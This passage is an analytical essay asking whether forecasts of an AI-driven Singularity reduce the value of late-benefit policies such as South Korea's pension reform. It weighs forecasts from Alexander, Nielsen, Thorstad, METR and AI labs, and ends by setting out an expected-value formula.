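# The Probability of a Singularity and the Priority of Near-Term Policy Work

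## The question and the argument behind it

A technological Singularity is a change in technology, probably driven by artificial intelligence (AI), so deep that earlier forecasts stop being useful. Some writers think one is likely within decades. If they are right, much ordinary policy work, such as keeping a pension fund solvent for the 2070s or campaigning to raise the birth rate, prepares for a world that may never arrive. How much this reduces the value of such work depends on how likely the Singularity is to come before the benefits do, and on how much of the benefit would survive it.

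In South Korea, for example, the ruling and opposition parties agreed in March 2025 to raise the national pension contribution rate from 9% to 13%, by half a percentage point a year from 2026 to 2033, according to The Asia Business Daily's *National Pension Reform Buys Time, but Fundamental Solutions Remain Unresolved*. The OECD projects that the pension fund, which would have run out in 2057, will now last until 2065. Workers start paying more in 2026, but most of what they are paying for is thirty or forty years away.

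South Korea's National Assembly Budget Office thinks the country still needs further fiscal measures. A thirty-year-old official in Seoul could spend a career on the next round of reform, but even if everything goes well, the results will not appear until after 2065, when the official is nearly seventy. The official could instead do work with a quicker return, such as getting existing benefits to people who are already old. Should the chance of a Singularity before 2065 tip the choice?

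Forecasts that far ahead are uncertain anyway. The US Social Security Administration (2025), reporting the Korean government's own estimates, put the depletion date without reform at 2050, seven years earlier than the OECD did, and the date with reform at 2064 or perhaps 2071. The stock market then rose, and the fund's reserves grew from 1,036 trillion won at the end of 2023 to 1,458 trillion two years later. Lee (2026), in *Stock rally halts Korea's pension reform debate*, reported that the gains had pushed back the projected depletion date and removed the urgency from further reform. Pension actuaries know how to handle errors that move the date by some years, but after a Singularity it might no longer make sense to ask when the fund will run out.

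### When the work happens and when it pays

Near-term policy work is policy work that people do now, through existing institutions, whenever its benefits arrive. An early-benefit policy brings most of its benefits within about ten years, and a late-benefit policy brings most of them after several decades. The Korean reform is near-term work on a late-benefit policy. Even its pension increase comes late, because the target pension, which rises from 40% to 43% of earnings, is for an average earner who has contributed for forty years.

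The argument that the Singularity makes near-term policy work pointless applies to only some of today's politics. Near-term work is easily confused with near-term results, and a reader who confuses them may think the argument applies to all of today's politics.

The other term needed is credence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains as a degree of belief, or how strongly a person believes something. A credence of 0.9 that a Singularity will come before 2100 is one person's judgement, not a measurement, and another well-informed person may hold a quite different one. The remaining 0.1 is the first person's credence in the no-Singularity scenario, in which no such change happens before the date that matters for the policy, here 2100. That date varies between policies, so the same person can consistently think the scenario very likely for a policy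 whose benefits come in 2030 and very unlikely for one whose benefits come in 2100.

### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, as 1/x does at zero. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial essay on his fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation between them in which the word was a metaphor for history. They discussed how the ever faster progress of technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs as they knew them could not go on.

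The British mathematician I. J. Good then supplied a mechanism. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could do better again. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". Good expected that first machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry and later ones to be made by machines. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* reprints the argument.

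Good's definition is about what a machine can do. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made the idea into one about what people can know. In a 1983 magazine piece that Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes at length, Vinge compared the transition to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, gave the version that stuck: "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". The cause would be intelligence greater than human, and Vinge saw four ways to get it: computers that "wake up", large networks that do, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. (Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more probable than not within the twentieth century.)

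Vinge's half of the idea poses the greater problem for policy. A pension ministry can plan for clever machines if it can still predict roughly what they will do to wages and lifespans, but it cannot plan past a point where its models no longer apply. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) divided Singularity talk into three schools, which a page on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, pairs with their best-known exponents: the intelligence explosion with Good, the event horizon with Vinge, and accelerating change with the futurist Ray Kurzweil. In its strong form, the accelerating change school holds that technology follows smooth, usually exponential curves. If so, the future should be fairly easy to forecast, which is nearly the opposite of Vinge's claim.

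### Scott Alexander on underpopulation

*Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries*, a post by the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a brief case for ignoring the late 21st century. The post is about whether falling birth rates are a crisis. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released a reading of it on 5 August.

Most of the answer is demographic. Alexander points out that world population will keep rising for about eighty years, largely because of sub-Saharan Africa. By 2100, the United States grows from about 330 million to 430 million, mostly through immigration, while Germany falls from 80 million to 70 million. China falls from 1.4 billion to 800 million and Japan from 125 million to 70 million, but both would still have more people than in the early 1900s, when the size of their populations terrified Western writers.

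He concedes more on economics. With fewer workers for each pensioner, either the young pay more or the old get less, and he expects people to adjust mainly by retiring later. Fewer people also means fewer researchers, but he thinks ideas are getting harder to find so quickly that population hardly matters. If innovation is going to fall to 10% of its present level by 2100, a population 30% smaller takes it to 7%. An earlier essay, *1960* (Alexander, 2019), had treated the link between population and invention as the main driver of history. It was about Heinz von Foerster, whose equations had population and technology speeding up each other's growth until growth became infinite in 2026. Population growth slowed in the 1960s and the forecast failed. The essay suggested that AI might revive the process by turning money into researchers.

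One of the ordinary reasons also depends on AI. Alexander says that a labour shortage and mass technological unemployment are opposite problems, so a person has to choose which to worry about. That seems right as a prediction about one country at one time, but it is less convincing as advice to a government, which has reason to prepare for either if it does not know which is coming.

The post's milder conclusion, that underpopulation will be unpleasant in some countries but should not be anyone's top priority, does not depend on the argument that follows. A reader who sees no chance of a Singularity could still accept it, along with nearly all of the reasoning so far.

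Alexander grants that his earlier points may sound half-hearted, and that someone could always ask about 2200 or 2300 instead. "My real argument," he writes, "is that 2100 is not a real year." He defines a singularity as a change so profound that "it's not worth speculating about what happens afterwards", which is Vinge's event horizon. He thinks one will probably happen before 2100 if humanity does not die of something else first. He considers AI the most likely cause, and expects genetic engineering for intelligence to bring one about if AI does not. These are the first and last of Vinge's four routes to a singularity. He puts the chance that neither does so at "maybe" 5–10% and declines to think much about what he calls a "weird sliver of probability space".

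He has begun to doubt even 2050, giving "even odds it happens". By this he seems to mean even odds that 2050 will be recognisable to someone from 2022, so that a forecast about, say, the main issues in US politics could turn out true or false. Adapting a line from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, he concludes that worrying about underpopulation in 2100 is like worrying about underpopulation on Mars.

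The 5–10% is the chance of no Singularity given that nothing else kills everyone first, and Alexander does not say how likely such a catastrophe is. If, for illustration, it had a 10% chance of happening before 2100, the chance of a Singularity would be between 81% and 85.5%, and the chance of an ordinary 2100 would be between 4.5% and 9%. A pension reform would achieve nothing if everyone were dead, so the probability that a policy with very late effects works as planned is slightly below the figure in the post.

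Alexander also thinks that, even if the trends stop short of a Singularity, they will probably be big enough to make underpopulation not worth speculating about. His example is a slow genetic decline in average intelligence, which would come to 2.5 IQ points by 2100 on the disputed estimate he uses. This decline would hardly matter if parents could choose their children's intelligence by then. This claim is more modest than the one about 2100 not being real, because it only requires one remedy to outweigh one problem, even if the rest of the future remains as foreseeable as before.

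### The argument in three premises

Alexander was writing about a single worry. But the last part of his post does not depend on anything peculiar to births, and the same reasoning would cover the Korean pension fund or a long-run target for public debt. In general form:

1. A Singularity will probably come before the policy pays.
2. After a Singularity, the policy's effect is nil, or nobody can foresee it.
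3. The scenario that remains, in which there is no Singularity, is too improbable to deserve attention.

So the policy does not deserve attention now.

Premise 2 combines two ideas, and Alexander uses both. When he asks whether rich countries will seriously be worrying about labour shortages in 2100, he means that the problem will have gone away, so solving it is worth nothing. When he says that speculation is not worthwhile, he means that the effect could be anything. But then it might be very large, and counting it as zero requires assuming that the good and bad possibilities roughly balance, which the post does not argue for.

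Premise 3 is a rule about which scenarios deserve attention. Two people can agree that the scenario has a 5–10% probability and still disagree about whether to drop it, since that depends partly on the stakes.

The argument requires all three premises to hold for the same policy, and the first fails for policies whose benefits arrive early. One example is a policy whose benefits arrive between 2027 and 2036. Anyone who thinks the world has an even chance of still being recognisable in 2050 must give it at least an even chance of being recognisable in 2036, so a Singularity is not probable before the benefits arrive. A Singularity in 2040 would also not undo the benefits people had already received. The conclusion therefore follows, if at all, only for policies whose benefits arrive late.

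Alexander's own numbers narrow the argument's scope further. Linear interpolation between his two figures gives a no-Singularity probability of roughly 44% in 2057, when the Korean fund would have run out without the reform, and about 37% in 2065. This estimate is crude, because only the figure for 2100 is explicitly conditional on survival, and forecasts have moved since 2022. But Premise 3 applies only once the probability has fallen to something like 5–10%, which on his figures happens close to 2100. If the official in Seoul accepted everything in the post, and a Singularity would wipe out the benefit of pension reform completely, the career would still lose only somewhat more than half of its expected value.

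Campbell, in *Against "Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries"*, answers Alexander from an actuary's point of view and never mentions the Singularity. The reply doesn't need to, because the costs of slow population growth it describes fall well before 2050, and an argument about 2100 does not address them. Campbell writes that many US public pension plans assume a growing number of taxpayers, and that the Social Security trust fund, which helps pay federal retirement benefits, was about a decade from running out. Detroit had already cut payments to retirees, and pensioners in Prichard, Alabama, had gone more than a year without any.

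But that does not quite defend policies to raise the birth rate. A child born this year will pay little or no payroll tax for about twenty years, so extra births will not help a fund that runs out in ten. Higher contributions, lower benefits or more working-age immigrants could help before then. Premise 1 is about when a remedy starts to help, which can be long after the problem begins.

The word "Singularity" also has to mean the same thing in every premise, and the way people used it in 2026 makes that harder. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) is a speech that the Anthropic cofounder gave to economists and officials in October. He quoted Vinge's line about discarded models and declared that the singularity was here. But he then predicted much faster science and urged his audience to prepare for it, which is sensible advice only if some forecasts still work.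 *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) describes similar announcements by Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe, though the Stripe letter itself called the term "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity" (quoted in Shivam, *AI singularity explained*).

If the Singularity is what Clark describes, premise 1 is already true, but premise 2 is false because Korea still has a pension fund and people can still usefully argue about when it will run out of money. In Alexander's sense, premise 2 is close to true by definition, at least the part about foreseeing, so the argument depends mainly on premise 1.

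## Which event is being forecast, and how likely it is

Premise 1 of the argument against late-benefit policies is that a Singularity will probably come before the policies deliver their benefits. Most forecasts people cite for this premise are about a different event, such as the arrival of AGI. If the head of an AI laboratory is right to expect "AGI by 2029", that alone would not make a pension projection for 2065 meaningless. Several further steps would have to follow, and each has its own probability.

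### From a capable machine to an unrecognisable world

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do, though the details are unsettled. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy institute RAND, lists eight definitions in use. One requires only that AI do most economically valuable work at a human level, while another requires that it beat the best human professionals at virtually everything.

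Rapid self-improvement begins when AI does nearly all the work of developing better AI, so that each generation speeds up the next. If this continues long enough, it becomes Good's intelligence explosion. Explosive economic growth refers to output, and a common benchmark is growth ten times faster than today's. An economy growing at 3% a year doubles in about 23 years, and one growing at 30% doubles in under three. Forecasters often use this benchmark as a test for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Vinge's Singularity is a world changed beyond recognition, and it is the only one of these events that premise 1 is about.

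Each of these events could happen without the next. AGI might not lead to rapid self-improvement if computing power, rather than the number of researchers, limits AI research. Highly capable software might not lead to explosive growth if factories, permits and power lines still take years. Even explosive growth might leave the world recognisable, though much richer.

Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish when a capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when society measurably changes. American factories took two to four decades to get the productivity gains from electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the old delays may not apply to software. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right, because they are forecasting different events.

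Alexander himself now distinguishes between these events. In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), he defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He gives the "diffusion gap", the time between AGI and AI actually doing half of those jobs, an even chance of lasting less than ten years. He also gives even odds that AI will be obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields within four years of AGI. So in most of the futures he imagines, superhuman AI arrives before the diffusion gap ends.

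His last gap ends with what he calls Bostromian superintelligence (after the philosopher Nick Bostrom), an AI that could advance technology by a century in one year if given laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that this comes within two years after AGI, 50% within ten and 75% within fifty.

The century-a-year AI is the closest of Alexander's milestones to a Singularity. He gives a 75% chance to AGI by 2045, and the same chance to a gap of under fifty years between AGI and the century-a-year AI. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, and the century-a-year AI would then exist by 2095. This is a minimum, because other combinations also meet that date, and because Alexander thinks that some of the same obstacles, such as a shortage of computing power, could delay both, which makes them more likely to occur together. Linear interpolation between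 his figures gives roughly 50–60% by 2065, depending on how late the slow cases fall. That is close to the 63% that interpolating his 2022 figures gave for a Singularity by the same year. He gives even odds of AGI by 2034, but taking that as his date for the Singularity would be wrong by decades.

### Nielsen's chain

The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, a blog post from shortly before his 2011 book on open science, tried to work out what range of answers a sensible person could give. He took three events from Vinge's essay. A is the building of computers with at least human intelligence within 100 years. B is those computers rapidly and repeatedly raising their own intelligence until they are far beyond people. C is the resulting transformation of the world into something unrecognisable. Then

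p(C) = p(C|B) × p(B|A) × p(A)

where p(B|A) means the probability of B if A happens. The equation holds because, as Nielsen sets things up, C cannot happen without B and B cannot happen without A.

Nielsen asked which probabilities would show overconfidence, rather than arguing for particular values. Someone who gives A a 1% chance is claiming a deep insight into how human thought differs from computing, and he thought nobody had one. Someone who gives it 99% is ruling out unknown obstacles, as well as the few per cent chance that civilisation suffers a major setback within the century. So he allowed 0.1 to 0.9 for A, the same for B given A, and 0.2 to 0.9 for C given B. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.2%, and multiplying the high ends gives about 73%. Nielsen regarded both as extreme. A more moderate person might use 0.2 to 0.8 for each of the first two and 0.3 to 0.8 for the last, which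 gives a range of about 1% to 50%.

An anonymous commenter on the post objected that the answer depends on how many steps the author chooses to write down. The commenter argued that the product would fall if the author added a step between B and C, such as the new intelligences caring about the physical world at all instead of retreating into virtual worlds of their own. Nielsen replied that the extra step wouldn't change the product. If C requires the extra step, B′, then p(C|B) = p(C|B′) × p(B′|B), so the new factors must multiply to the old one.

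The commenter replied, I think fairly, that nobody would fill in the numbers that way. Under Nielsen's approach, each step gets its own "reasonable" range, so replacing one step at 0.2 to 0.9 with two steps at that same range changes the result to 0.04 to 0.81.

The identity only helps someone who starts with a probability for the whole stretch and then divides it up. Someone who builds the total from its parts would have to allow about 0.95 for each of two steps to keep the top of the range at 0.9, and 0.95 is overconfident by Nielsen's rule.

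The three-factor chain can also underestimate the chance of a Singularity, because it leaves out other routes that add to that chance. Another commenter pointed out that software minds could transform the economy by being easy to copy and fast to run, without becoming much cleverer than people. Nielsen agreed that such a world would be remarkable. Alexander's second route, genetic engineering for intelligence, bypasses A.

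If AGI is now certain, so that p(A) is 1, Nielsen's wide range becomes 2% to 81% and his moderate range 6% to 64%. Alexander's 90–95% for a Singularity before 2100 is above both. To reach it through the chain, someone must assign a probability of about 0.95 or more to each of the two remaining steps, and a forecast of AGI doesn't justify those probabilities, however early the date.

### Ten steps and 0.4%

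Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used the same method with ten steps. They wrote for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They forecast a demanding event, in which AI can quickly and cheaply learn to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less and is already at work on a large scale. Each step's probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

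| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Huge growth in chip and power production | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
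| No delay that AI itself causes | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated the obvious objection, writing that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They responded that they had looked for parallel routes and had made the later probabilities conditional on the earlier steps. For example, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories much faster than today's world does.

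Three years later, the early steps look too pessimistic. The 16% for running costs came largely from an estimate of the brain's computing power and an expectation that hardware would become at most about a hundred times more efficient in fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues report that progress has been faster than was assumed in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, which was also based on the brain. Its median was around 2050, and versions with newer data give about 2030. The large technology companies were also spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure, which helps with chips and power.

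Other steps are still open. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, listed continuous learning and memory among the unsolved problems in April 2026, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In January he had said robotics was still a long way off. Deliberate delay looks more plausible than it did. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called in September for the industry to slow down, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

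The result depends heavily on the early rows of the table. Treating both software steps as certain raises it from 0.4% to 1.7%. Treating the running-cost step as certain too raises it to about 10%, and adding chips and power raises it to 23%. The remaining uncertainties are robots and the five ways of being derailed. The derailment probabilities also depend on the date, because a war or a depression has less time to interfere if the technology arrives in 2030 than if it arrives in 2042.

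None of these totals is the probability of a Singularity, because one might happen without cheap robots and might not happen even if AI could do everyone's job at $25 an hour.

### Whether the growth can feed itself

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants human-level AI for the sake of argument and disputes the next step, Nielsen's step B. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, is that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He stresses that this is a strong claim. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold increase would take twenty years. In a model of Bostrom's, the first doubling takes seven and a half months, intelligence increases a thousandfold within eighteen months, and it then approaches infinity.

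Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis starts with a low probability and needs a great deal of evidence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, as they have in other fields of research. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, but their research productivity fell eighteen-fold, and they made up the difference with more money and people. Bottlenecks could also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes instantaneous and the last tenth takes as long as before, the whole process runs only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms set further limits. Finally, large increases in computing power have tended to produce modest gains in performance. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say that computers became more intelligent by the same factor.

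Thorstad also finds the opposing arguments thin. The philosopher David Chalmers supports the idea that cleverer designers build proportionately cleverer machines, and his evidence is a comparison between Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, and an average person, who invented nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is a single data point from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made.

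The best reply is that ideas do get harder to find, but what matters is whether the supply of research grows faster than the difficulty. Suppose each doubling of AI capability makes the next doubling need twice as much research. If each doubling also triples the research that AI can do, every doubling takes two-thirds as long as the one before. Starting from a first doubling of one year, ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, take just under three years. If each doubling instead raises AI's research output by only half, with difficulty rising at the same rate as before, every doubling takes a third longer than the last, and the same ten need about fifty years. Thorstad notes that several models of an intelligence explosion already include falling research productivity, so the dispute is over whether the supply of research or its difficulty grows faster, and for how long.

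There was little direct evidence when he wrote, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides some. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with access to internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models had been gaining on a combined benchmark index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the processing power used to build a model. As recently as the spring, Todd had thought it too early to tell whether AI was speeding up its own development (*Are the last 3 months the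 start of an AI acceleration?*).

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the 1.9 figure. Other methods of analysis gave values from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's own warnings that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders have to take much on trust.

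Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, while the company's models improved only about twice as fast. METR treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence. But if it is even roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity did not lead to faster model improvement, which favours Thorstad because a bottleneck would have this effect. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) also reports that people still direct the work, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

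By contrast, METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

The feedback that Good described in 1965 has probably started, and that should raise anyone's estimate of p(B|A). But the evidence comes from one company over one year, which makes it a local observation of the kind Thorstad objected to in Chalmers. Nobody has yet seen whether the loop continues through ten doublings.

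Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than premise 1 requires, so a reader can accept his whole case and still doubt that 2065 will look ordinary. He sets aside weaker economic claims, which he says deserve serious consideration. Even his bottleneck example allows a tenfold speed-up. Ten years of technical progress every year for a decade could invalidate a forecast for 2065 without any machine becoming a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

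### The forecasts of late 2026

METR's findings greatly changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, which wrote the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the project's newest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say that a Superhuman AI Researcher will likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather have only its automated researchers than the best human team in the world with no AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

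They reached 2027 by several methods. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of that year, and extending employees' reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. These methods overlap, and the group names the METR report as its biggest single source, so the doubts about the 1.9 figure also apply to these dates. Before the report, even the group's most aggressive forecast put the chance of so large a speed-up by November below 4%.

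Within a year, the group has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. The Japanese editor 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, reported that the group's December 2025 model had moved the dates about four years later, to 2031 for AI that can do nearly all software development and 2034 for superintelligence. By April, *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his own date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported only slightly shorter timelines. Swings of this size matter a great deal for a policy that pays between 2027 and 2036, but much less for the Korean pension fund, because more than thirty years remain before 2065 whether AI takes over AI research in 2027 or 2031. The larger uncertainty for the fund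 is what happens in those years.

Other readers of the same report did not go as far as the group in their conclusions. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz estimates the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against plans that fail if things take longer.

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecasts an easier milestone, "minimal AGI", which can handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically perform. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he expects it to be followed three to six years later by full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. In September 2026 he was still comfortable with a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety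 controls, FT reports*.

Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. He means a system with all human cognitive abilities, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity. In December 2025 he thought this might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 his estimate was two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, and he gave no probability. He has also acknowledged that some of his urgent language is meant to make governments pay attention. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) accepts Hassabis's definition and does not expect AGI of that kind this decade.

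Large panels give later dates, partly because their answers are older. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median AI researcher gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. In the 2022 survey, the date was 2060. For the full automation of labour, the 2023 median was 2116. Wording explains part of the 69-year gap between the 2023 answers, since a machine that outperforms people at every task could presumably do their jobs. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though its criteria are easier to meet than most definitions of AGI.

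Experts also differ widely, which the medians don't show. Sarma and colleagues also summarise a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of a set of famously hard problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% or more, and another quarter put it at 30% or less.

Sarma and colleagues decline to give a date of their own. They advise governments to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, because the field has almost no resolved predictions to judge its forecasters by.

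### What investors seem to expect

Long-term interest rates offer a way to check what people expect without asking them. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers have to offer them higher interest. Economists often write this as r = ρ + θg, where r is the interest rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. People who expect to die sooner also have less reason to save, which pushes rates up too.

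In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning and concluded that long-term real interest rates were too low for markets to be expecting either explosive growth or extinction from AI within thirty years. If they were right, investors at the time thought premise 1 was unlikely to hold for any policy whose benefits would arrive before the 2050s.

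It is less clear how much this argument should change anyone else's view. An investor who disagrees with the market may have to wait decades to be proved right, and the winnings would be useless if humanity went extinct. The argument also concerns only growth and death, so interest rates would not reflect a Singularity that left bondholders' consumption roughly unchanged. A rise in rates since 2023 would not settle the question, because government borrowing and data-centre construction can also raise them.

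Company spending suggests the opposite. Sarma and colleagues treat the hundreds of billions going into AI infrastructure as an implicit forecast by the firms involved, but they add that a firm may spend because it fears a competitor will get there first. A company can also earn back its spending on a data centre from ordinary AI. Neither signal comes close to establishing a probability for Vinge's event.

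### The forecasts side by side

Only the first two rows below concern a Singularity, and neither is recent. Converting any row into a yearly probability requires a further assumption about how the probability is spread over time.

| Source | Event | Date | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, 2022 | Singularity, if nothing else kills everyone first | Before 2100 | 90–95% |
| Nielsen | Singularity through self-improving AI | Within 100 years of about 2011 | 0.2% to just over 70%; moderate range 1–50% |
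| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders | AI doing nearly all valuable tasks at human cost, at scale | By 2043 | 0.4% |
| Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027, 2034 and 2045 | 25%, 50% and 75% |
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | "Likely", without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | Before 2028 | 35–65% |
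| Zvi | Superhuman AI Researcher | During 2027 | Somewhat under 50% |
| Legg, September 2026, in CNA | Minimal AGI | By 2028 | 50% |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide | AGI with all human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | None given |
| Marcus | AGI in Hassabis's sense | This decade | Not expected; no figure given |
| 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Machines outperform people at every task | By 2047 | 50% |
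| 2023 survey, in Sarma and colleagues | Full automation of labour | By 2116 | 50% |
| Metaculus, in Sarma and colleagues | AGI under the site's own criteria | By about 2033 | 50% |

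## How a policy's value depends on the credence

A minister who accepts one of these forecasts still has to judge what it means for a particular policy. How the credence affects the policy's value depends on when the benefits are due. A benefit arrives as planned if no Singularity has happened by the year it is due; otherwise, only some share of it is left.

### The formula

Let b(t) be the benefit that the policy would bring in year t if the world stayed ordinary, and let S(t) be the chance that no Singularity has happened by then. The rest of the probability, 1 − S(t), is the credence that one has. The retention factor r is the share of the yearly benefit that survives a Singularity. It is 0 if nothing survives, 1 if everything does, and above 1 if the benefit grows. (This r has nothing to do with the interest rate in the previous section.)

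In year t, then, the policy brings b(t) with probability S(t), and r × b(t) with probability 1 − S(t). Multiplying each amount by its probability and adding up the years gives

expected value = Σ b(t) × [S(t) + (1 − S(t)) × r]

Premise 1 of the argument against late-benefit policies means that S(t) is small in the years when the policy's benefits arrive. The strongest version of premise 2 sets r to 0. Premise 3, that the remaining scenario is too improbable to deserve attention, has no counterpart in the formula. If S(t) is 0.05 and r is 0, a benefit counts for a twentieth of its full value, so whether it is still worth pursuing depends on how large that full value is.

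Someone who cannot tell what a Singularity would do to a policy's benefit should set r to the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If there is a 90% chance that the benefit vanishes and a 10% chance that it continues unchanged, r is 0.1. It is also 0.1 if there is a 99% chance that the benefit vanishes and a 1% chance that it grows tenfold.

### Clancy's two regimes

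Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, uses nearly the same structure to ask whether faster science does more good than harm. Science raises incomes and lengthens lives, usually after a long delay, but it may also let small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. Weighing these benefits against the risk requires forecasting decades ahead, and he doubts that the world will stay predictable for that long.

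His solution is to divide the future into two "epistemic regimes". Long-run trends are a useful guide to what a policy will do only while the current regime lasts. That regime could end because AI causes explosive growth, humanity goes extinct, or a nuclear war destroys civilisation. It could also end because people can no longer tell whether a policy's net effect is good or bad, an idea close to Vinge's event horizon.

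Suppose that n(t) people are alive in year t with average welfare u(t) if the current regime still holds, and n̂(t) people with average welfare û(t) if it has ended. Total expected welfare is then

V = Σ { S(t) × n(t) × u(t) + (1 − S(t)) × n̂(t) × û(t) }

where S(t) now means the chance that the regime has lasted until year t. Clancy writes this chance as p^t, with p as the yearly chance of staying in the regime, although one of his headings describes p as the chance of leaving. To avoid the confusion, let h be the yearly chance of leaving, so that S(t) = (1 − h)^t.

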